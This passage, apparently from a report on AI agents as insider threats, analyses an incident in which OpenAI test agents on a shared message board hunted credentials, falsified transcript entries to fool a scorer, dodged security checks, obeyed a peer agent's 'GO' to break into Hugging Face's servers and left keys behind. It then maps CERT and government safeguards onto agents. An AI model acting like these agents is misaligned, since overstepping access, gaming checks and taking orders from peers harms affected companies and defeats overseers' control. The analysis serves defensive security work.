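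Some agents searched for credentials, some investigated the scorer, and others tried to alter the records of their own actions. They used the words "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from acting. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began cryptographically signing messages to prove who had written them.

Coordination often failed. One agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Others ignored requests to pause and interfered with their peers' work. Signing messages didn't always help, since at least one agent apparently trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

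Some agents gave up their chance of passing. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents that had almost used up their budgets and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their tasks. One agent under this kind of pressure wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Many of these agents thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag and believed that the scorer would fail them for it. But one of them still had a very large budget left. It hesitated, then agreed after other agents urged it to go ahead.

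The accomplices in the bank fraud cases mostly wanted a share of the money. The agents rarely traded explicitly, and most shared discoveries without asking for anything in return. An investigator who looked for payments or personal ties between the agents would have found almost nothing.

### Taking orders from another instance

One agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after writing that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

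The agent that posted "GO" was another test subject and had no authority to permit an attack on Hugging Face. The agent that obeyed it had already identified the reason not to proceed.

Training may explain some of this. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents in certain settings, where a request from another agent is a legitimate instruction. An agent could have carried that habit over to the message board. Wijk and colleagues mention this possibility, but testing it was outside the scope of their investigation.

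The example also makes it harder to say who is directing an insider. The instruction to attack came from within the group, whose members had changed one another's goals over several days. No outsider had hijacked the agent, and no user had ordered the attack.

### The agents that refused

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that people on the board were breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical," and added, "We won't." Another agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete the company's machines.

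A third agent found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the third agent complied. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed the email had originally found the Hugging Face credentials, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person even though it was helping to break into a company.

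Few agents that knew about the attack refused to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that recognised the attack was outside its intended scope but continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

A search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found no agent that tried to tell a human, and between three and six that considered it. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the message board instead. The test gave them no obvious reporting channel, which may partly explain why they didn't report, but they didn't look for one either. An employer that expects colleagues to report misconduct, as they did in many of the bank fraud cases, would have had no warning from these agents.

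The agents also altered some records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers, although agents often tried to avoid automated security checks. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That appears to conflict with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the two accounts refer to different logs.

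### Copies that differ but influence one another

Although nearly all the agents shared one model's weights, some coordinated, some followed, and a few refused. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 that did were 6% of the total. Agents were more likely to use it when their tasks were harder and when OpenAI had given them more time to reason.

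The agents on the board were far from independent. About 20% of them were taking part in the attack before one confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose quickly to more than 90%. The agents' behavior was therefore partly correlated, and the correlation increased once a promising method was available to all of them.

The agents' mailboxes show how similarity and influence can produce the same behaviour. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the message board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the earlier attempt. Others then copied the practice, and one wrote that it was adopting a new convention. An investigator who saw only the mailboxes couldn't tell which agents had come up with the idea themselves and which had copied it.

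The agents probably also cooperated more easily because they were copies. Many of their messages were so compressed that an outsider could hardly read them, but other agents seemed to understand them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents with the same or similar weights and tasks may already have shared the missing context.

On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software service and used them to regain administrator access. Human insiders also leave behind ways to get back in, such as the secret accounts in CERT's sabotage cases, but usually for their own use.

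### How far to trust the investigation

The outside investigators had unusually good access. They read unredacted transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, and The Decoder reports that METR itself thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The last omission matters because this was not the only case. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, and that the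 company had refused to tell two members of Congress whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld some details of how it trained and used the main model. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

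AI agents did much of the analysis, which is a less obvious weakness. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Once, it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

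Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them. The counts of messages and participating agents are fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. Claims that something was rare or absent, such as attempts to deceive humans, are less certain, because they depend on what the model noticed and reported.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

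Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argues that AI companies could give outside investigators much deeper access. Such investigators already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets to protect. This is a strong objection to the terms of the investigation, but it doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong. The report's findings also don't make OpenAI look good.

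Khlaaf also disputes how people describe the incident. In an interview that the AI Now Institute publicised on its website, she calls it a story about "OpenAI's lack of responsibility" and argues that talk of autonomous models helps the company avoid blame while making its products look powerful. She is right that OpenAI chose the safeguards and that its staff let the June run continue. Her claim that basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the incident is harder to accept, since the agents used several previously unknown software flaws. Weak safeguards explain why the agents were able to attack, but not why some joined and others refused.

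### One correction can reach every copy

Retraining a model changes every instance that runs on the new weights, whereas dismissing a saboteur leaves the attitudes of the remaining staff much as they were. Employers can also train their staff, but training thousands of people takes time and works better on some than on others.

After the incident, OpenAI began rewarding models in training for stopping when a task is broken and for distrusting unauthorised instructions from other agents. It also withdrew the research model from use and locked away its weights, whereas no employer could withdraw an entire type of employee.

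New instructions can also reach every instance at once. If a change made each of the company's 10,000 maintenance agents 100 times less likely to misuse its access, the expected number of misuses would fall from one a day to one every 100 days. But the agents could still misuse their access together, so days with misuse might become rarer without becoming less severe. A mistake in the new instructions would reach every instance too.

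A correction works only if the developer finds every copy. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still in use. Changing the weights also doesn't remove the keys and code that agents have already left in shared storage, where agents running on a different model can pick them up.

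## Which warning signs and safeguards from insider-threat work still apply to AI agents?

Employers had trouble with forgotten accounts and leftover keys long before they had AI agents, and CERT has published advice on the problem since 2005. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommends that employers separate duties, manage passwords strictly, log what employees do online and take extra care with system administrators.

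The seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 insider incidents and lists 22 practices. Some work only if an employer knows how an employee feels or what is going on in their life. Others limit what an account can do or rely on records of what it did. An AI agent has an account and leaves records but has no personal life, so the second group carries over much better than the first.

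| What the practices depend on | CERT's practices, shortened | Do they work on an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| **People's moods, circumstances and attitudes** | Respond to suspicious behaviour from hiring onwards; manage negative issues at work; be vigilant about social media; reduce stress and mistakes; train staff about insider threats; offer positive incentives | Mostly not, though a few help for other reasons |
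| **Limits on access** | Manage passwords and accounts; control privileged users; control remote access; separate duties and apply least privilege; agree security terms for cloud services; control system changes; stop data from leaving; remove access when someone departs | Yes, nearly all |
| **Records of activity** | Monitor actions and combine several sources of data; establish a baseline of normal behaviour | Yes, but baselines are harder to set |
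| **The organisation's own preparation** | Know the critical assets; run a formal programme; document and enforce rules; include insiders in risk assessments; keep secure backups; learn from past incidents | Yes, with little change |

The grouping is rough. CERT's practice on privileged users, for instance, covers both access controls and monitoring.

Identifying the critical assets is a good first step with an agent because it doesn't require a theory of the agent's motives. For each asset, Gardner and colleagues ask who has authorised access, what kind of access they have, how often anyone audits it, and how the organisation grants and revokes it. The security team then works out how each current or former user could do damage with their permissions and knowledge. A company asking these questions about its customer table might find that 40 instances of its maintenance agent can delete the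 whole table, and that they all log in with the password of an employee who moved to another department last year.

### Signs that depend on a person

CERT recommends that employers monitor and respond to suspicious or disruptive behaviour, beginning with the hiring process. In its sabotage cases, supervisors or coworkers had usually noticed something wrong before the attack. But AI agents have no counterpart to colleagues' reports that an administrator is bitter. When users complain that an agent ignores instructions, they are describing its work rather than its mood.

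CERT's own counts show that little of this advice transfers to AI agents. The most common stressors in its incident collection are dismissal (375 incidents), resignation (245), a change of position (55), a merger or acquisition (43) and money problems (33). The most common concerning behaviours include going to work for a competitor, disgruntlement and suspicious foreign travel. For an agent, the closest equivalent to any of these is a plan to replace it.

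The methods transfer much better. The five most common forms of sabotage in the same collection are changing critical data, deleting it, overloading a system so that nobody can use it, inserting malicious code and deceiving people. An agent with the right tools could do all five, so a security team planning for agents could keep CERT's list of methods almost unchanged and drop the list of stressors.

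CERT's advice that managers organise work to cause less stress and fewer mistakes also helps with agents, but for a different reason. Nobody has shown that agents suffer from stress, but they break more rules when the permitted way of doing a task keeps failing. An employer can reduce the pressure to break rules by checking that the task is possible and giving the agent an acceptable way to stop.

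The most detailed official advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also recommends configuring agents to stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer. It is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

A built-in way to object or report matters more for an agent than for an employee, because an employee can go to a manager, a lawyer or a regulator, while an agent has only the routes that its software provides. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no obvious way to report what the others were doing. Some evidence suggests that a way out helps, since Claude models in the 2026 labelling experiment usually took one when the researchers offered it.

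CERT's newer advice on positive incentives is harder to adapt to AI agents. Its researchers found that insider misbehaviour was less common where employees felt their organisation supported them. An agent's closest equivalent to an incentive is the reward it received in training, which is controlled by the developer rather than the company that uses the agent.

### Limits on access

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. Of the insider-threat safeguards, it applies best to AI agents because it works whatever the reason for the misuse. If a maintenance agent's credentials allow it to correct customer records but not to delete tables, the database will reject a command to delete a table whether the agent misread the table's name, took a shortcut or followed an attacker's hidden instruction.

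Least privilege may be easier to apply to agents than to people. An administrator does many different jobs and would find it tiresome to request a new password for each one, so companies tend to grant broad, permanent access. An agent's software can request credentials automatically. ASD and its partners recommend giving each agent a separate cryptographic identity and credentials that expire when the job is complete. A separate identity also prevents logs from recording an agent's actions under an employee's name. ASD and its partners also recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that software check permission for every request, because a permission granted at startup may be out of date an hour later.

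An agent's permissions also have to depend on who is asking. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company gives an agent broad access to install software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no permission to delete those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone uses to do what they could not do themselves.

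A human administrator might have wondered why a colleague wanted the logs deleted. The agent lacks that suspicion, so a company can compensate by checking the employee's permissions as well as the agent's. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The company, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an agent trying to finish quickly could otherwise decide that none do.

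All these limits have to be technical. Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent not to change anything, but nothing prevented it from deleting the database. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is their term for advanced AI, and their definition of a super intelligence agent would also fit an ordinary AI agent. The agencies advise organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

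Limiting access can create new risks with agents, as it can with people. In CERT's model of sabotage, restricting an employee's privileges may deepen a grievance. An agent that lacks the access it needs may look for another way to finish its task, such as using an administrator's password left in a file, so applying least privilege to an agent includes removing stray passwords.

A small case from Australia shows what can happen without such limits. ASD (2026) cites an ABC News report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agency rightly presents the case as an example of an agent achieving a goal in an unintended way. But if the assistant was using an ordinary customer's account, the gym had also made a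 basic mistake, because no customer should be able to remove another from a list.

Removing access promptly is also still a useful safeguard with AI agents. ASD and its partners recommend a registry of every authorised agent and key, which the company regularly compares with the agents actually running. Software then refuses access to anything not in the registry. The registry is reliable only if that comparison is thorough. OpenAI, for example, found another version of its withdrawn research model still in use.

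CERT advises employers to close an employee's access paths before dismissing them. This also makes sense for an agent, although the evidence comes from staged scenarios such as the blackmail in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. A company about to retire an agent loses nothing by revoking its credentials first.

Separation of duties needs the most adaptation. ASD and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Because copies of the same model may fail together, a company would get more protection if the second agent ran on a different developer's model, though how much more depends on how differently the two models behave.

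### Records of activity

CERT advises organisations to establish a baseline of normal behaviour for their networks and staff, so that unusual activity stands out. If an accountant who normally opens 20 files a day copies 5,000 on a Sunday night, the security team has reason to investigate.

A baseline works well for an agent with a fixed job. The maintenance agent runs the same checks every night, so an attempt to email the customer table to an outside address would be easy to notice. A baseline is much harder to set for a general-purpose agent that writes code, searches contracts and moves files in the same morning. ASD and its partners point out that agents may act differently even when given identical prompts.

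A poor baseline causes false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of which involves misuse, and its monitor catches 90% of misuse. If the monitor also flags 1% of ordinary sessions, the security team gets about 100 false alarms a day. If varied tasks raise that rate to 5%, the team gets about 500 a day, which is more than 550 for each real case caught because the monitor misses one case in ten.

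A company could look for misbehaviour by comparing its agents with one another, since it may have thousands of instances doing similar work. This would catch a single hijacked instance, but could fail badly when many instances misbehave together. During the attack on Hugging Face, a monitor that treated the majority's behaviour on the message board as normal would have flagged the agents that refused to take part.

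A better baseline for such an agent is its current task. The agencies recommend comparing what an agent is pursuing with its approved objectives. Moving files is then suspicious only if the task gives the agent no reason to move them.

Agents also have a readable chain of thought, which can provide warning signs that people don't. An investigator who sees that an agent deleted a table can look up what it wrote just before, which might be a misread name or a plan to hide a failure. This also makes false alarms easier to rule out. The main weakness is that a model can act on something it never writes down.

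The written reasoning is most useful when compared with the log. ASD and its partners recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. If the maintenance agent writes that it is repairing faulty records while the log shows it switching off the checks, a monitor could detect the mismatch without knowing why it arose.

Such records are hard to review. Long reasoning produces very large logs, and the agencies describe much of what is in them as repetitive or of little use for oversight. Agents can also work faster than people can follow. A company will probably need to use software for most of the reading, as OpenAI does with its internal coding agents, and it then has to test whether that software detects misconduct.

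Privacy law limits how closely an employer can watch its staff. Gardner and colleagues warn that under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an insider programme should collect only the personal information it needs. An agent has no rights under that law, so a company may record every word it writes. But the maintenance agent's records will contain customers' names and addresses, and the law protects those customers. A complete record also duplicates the data the agent handled, and the company has to protect both copies.

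### Apollo Research's memorandum

Apollo Research's June 2026 memorandum makes the most direct proposal to extend insider programmes to AI. In it, Pistillo and colleagues reduce the official definitions of insider risk to two elements. An insider has authorised access to an organisation's critical resources and takes actions, intentionally or not, that can damage national security.

There is good evidence that AI models meet the access element. The US Department of War has deployed models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. Staff can use the service to create agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

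For the second element, they match each harmful behaviour seen in experiments with a category from US security rules. For example, sabotage by a model could count as CISA's "virtual sabotage", which includes deleting code to prevent regular operations.

They classify blackmail as a potential leak, but the match is poor. The definition they cite describes a leak as a deliberate disclosure of classified information to the media, whereas the models in Anthropic's experiment threatened to tell a company's board about an affair. Security officers watching for leaks would probably miss this kind of threat.

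Pistillo and colleagues conclude from the two elements that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. One way to test this is to ask which parts of an insider programme would still work if agents replaced the staff it covers. The parts that deal with access and damage would still work. For example, the programme could revoke an agent's credentials as it does a person's.

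The parts of insider-threat work that deal with causes and warning signs would not apply to AI agents. An agent has no debts or foreign ties for a background investigator to check. The likely causes of its misconduct are its training, its instructions or a broken tool, and none of these would appear in a personnel file. This counts against the claim that human insiders and AI agents pose functionally indistinguishable risks, because a programme designed to detect one risk should then also detect the other.

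The memorandum's recommendations support this objection. The human measures that Pistillo and colleagues want to adapt include judging people against common guidelines, vetting them continuously, monitoring their activity on classified networks, and engaging those who seem to be on a path towards harm. For AI models, they recommend adversarial testing under the conditions in which the model will work, continuous monitoring that can block harmful actions, and control measures that prevent harm even if a model evades the testing and monitoring. Testing roughly replaces the guidelines and monitoring carries over almost directly, but none of the AI measures corresponds to engaging a troubled employee.

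These sensible recommendations don't depend on the claim that the risks are indistinguishable. Testing is arguably more informative for agents than for people, because an employer can put a model through a thousand simulated crises before deploying it, which isn't possible with a job applicant. However, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Pistillo and colleagues also want the government to define which behaviours would disqualify a model from access, with procedures for containing it, revoking its authority and reviewing the case. A security clearance covers one person, but thousands of instances of a model may run on the same weights. Disqualifying only one of them would achieve little, so a disqualification should cover every instance of that version. When a developer updates the weights, the organisation effectively has a new employee, and it should repeat the tests before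 letting the new version use the old credentials.

### The gap in US rules

The memorandum's claims about the wording of US rules are well supported. Pistillo and colleagues cite section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and a Defense Department instruction, both of which refer to "a person". The rules for contractors with access to classified information define an insider as "personnel".

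Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this gap may make AI models a greater national security risk than people, who are already covered by insider programmes, but the wording alone doesn't establish that. Agencies already monitor user activity on classified networks, so an agent working under an employee's account would appear in those records, although under the employee's name. Other security rules apply to software even if insider programmes don't. The gap is more serious after suspicious activity is detected, because an insider programme that covers only people has no procedure for investigating an agent or deciding whether it should keep its access.

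ASD and its partners instead describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to manage them within existing cyber security frameworks. They use the term "insider threat" for an agent that a malicious actor has compromised, and discuss shortcuts and deception by agents separately. They warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work well for agents.

CISA's publications reflect this division. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* (2026), the agency's insider guide belongs to its physical security section, alongside material on visitor screening. CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on agents separately, as a cybersecurity advisory, so a manager who read only the insider guide could miss the agency's most relevant advice on agents.

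Most of the safeguards that carry over, such as least privilege, logging and prompt removal of access, belong to both ordinary cyber security and insider programmes, so the choice between the two approaches makes little practical difference to them. Insider programmes mainly add a team that investigates harm done through valid accounts. Such a team could be useful for investigating agents, even if it had to learn new warning signs.

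The larger disagreement is between official advice and what governments do. ASD and its partners, including the NSA and CISA, recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but staff at the Department of War can create agents for sensitive data. The guidance isn't binding, and the department may have safeguards that make up for the extra risk. But an organisation that gives agents access to sensitive data can't rely on advice written for low-risk work.

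The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA fills part of the gap by defining an incident by what an agent does, without requiring a person to have caused it. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so a hijacked agent doesn't count. If the maintenance agent switched off the data checks to reach zero failures, that would probably be a control incident, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent was malicious.

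The definition also avoids the problem of intent, which makes human cases hard to classify. But investigators still need to know whether an attacker was involved, and a hidden instruction may be difficult to find in a long record. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may also apply to companies that use such agents.

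Several of the practices address problems that rarely arise with people. The three bodies recommend limiting agents to intended communication channels and discarding infrastructure after one use, which would also remove any keys that agents had left there. They also recommend that organisations record near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. For agents, near-misses are the closest thing to a precursor, since they can give warning without revealing anything about a state of mind.

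Recording such events helps only if someone acts on them, as the missed early signs at OpenAI showed. The guidance therefore includes verifying and strengthening containment after an incident, before letting agents resume work.
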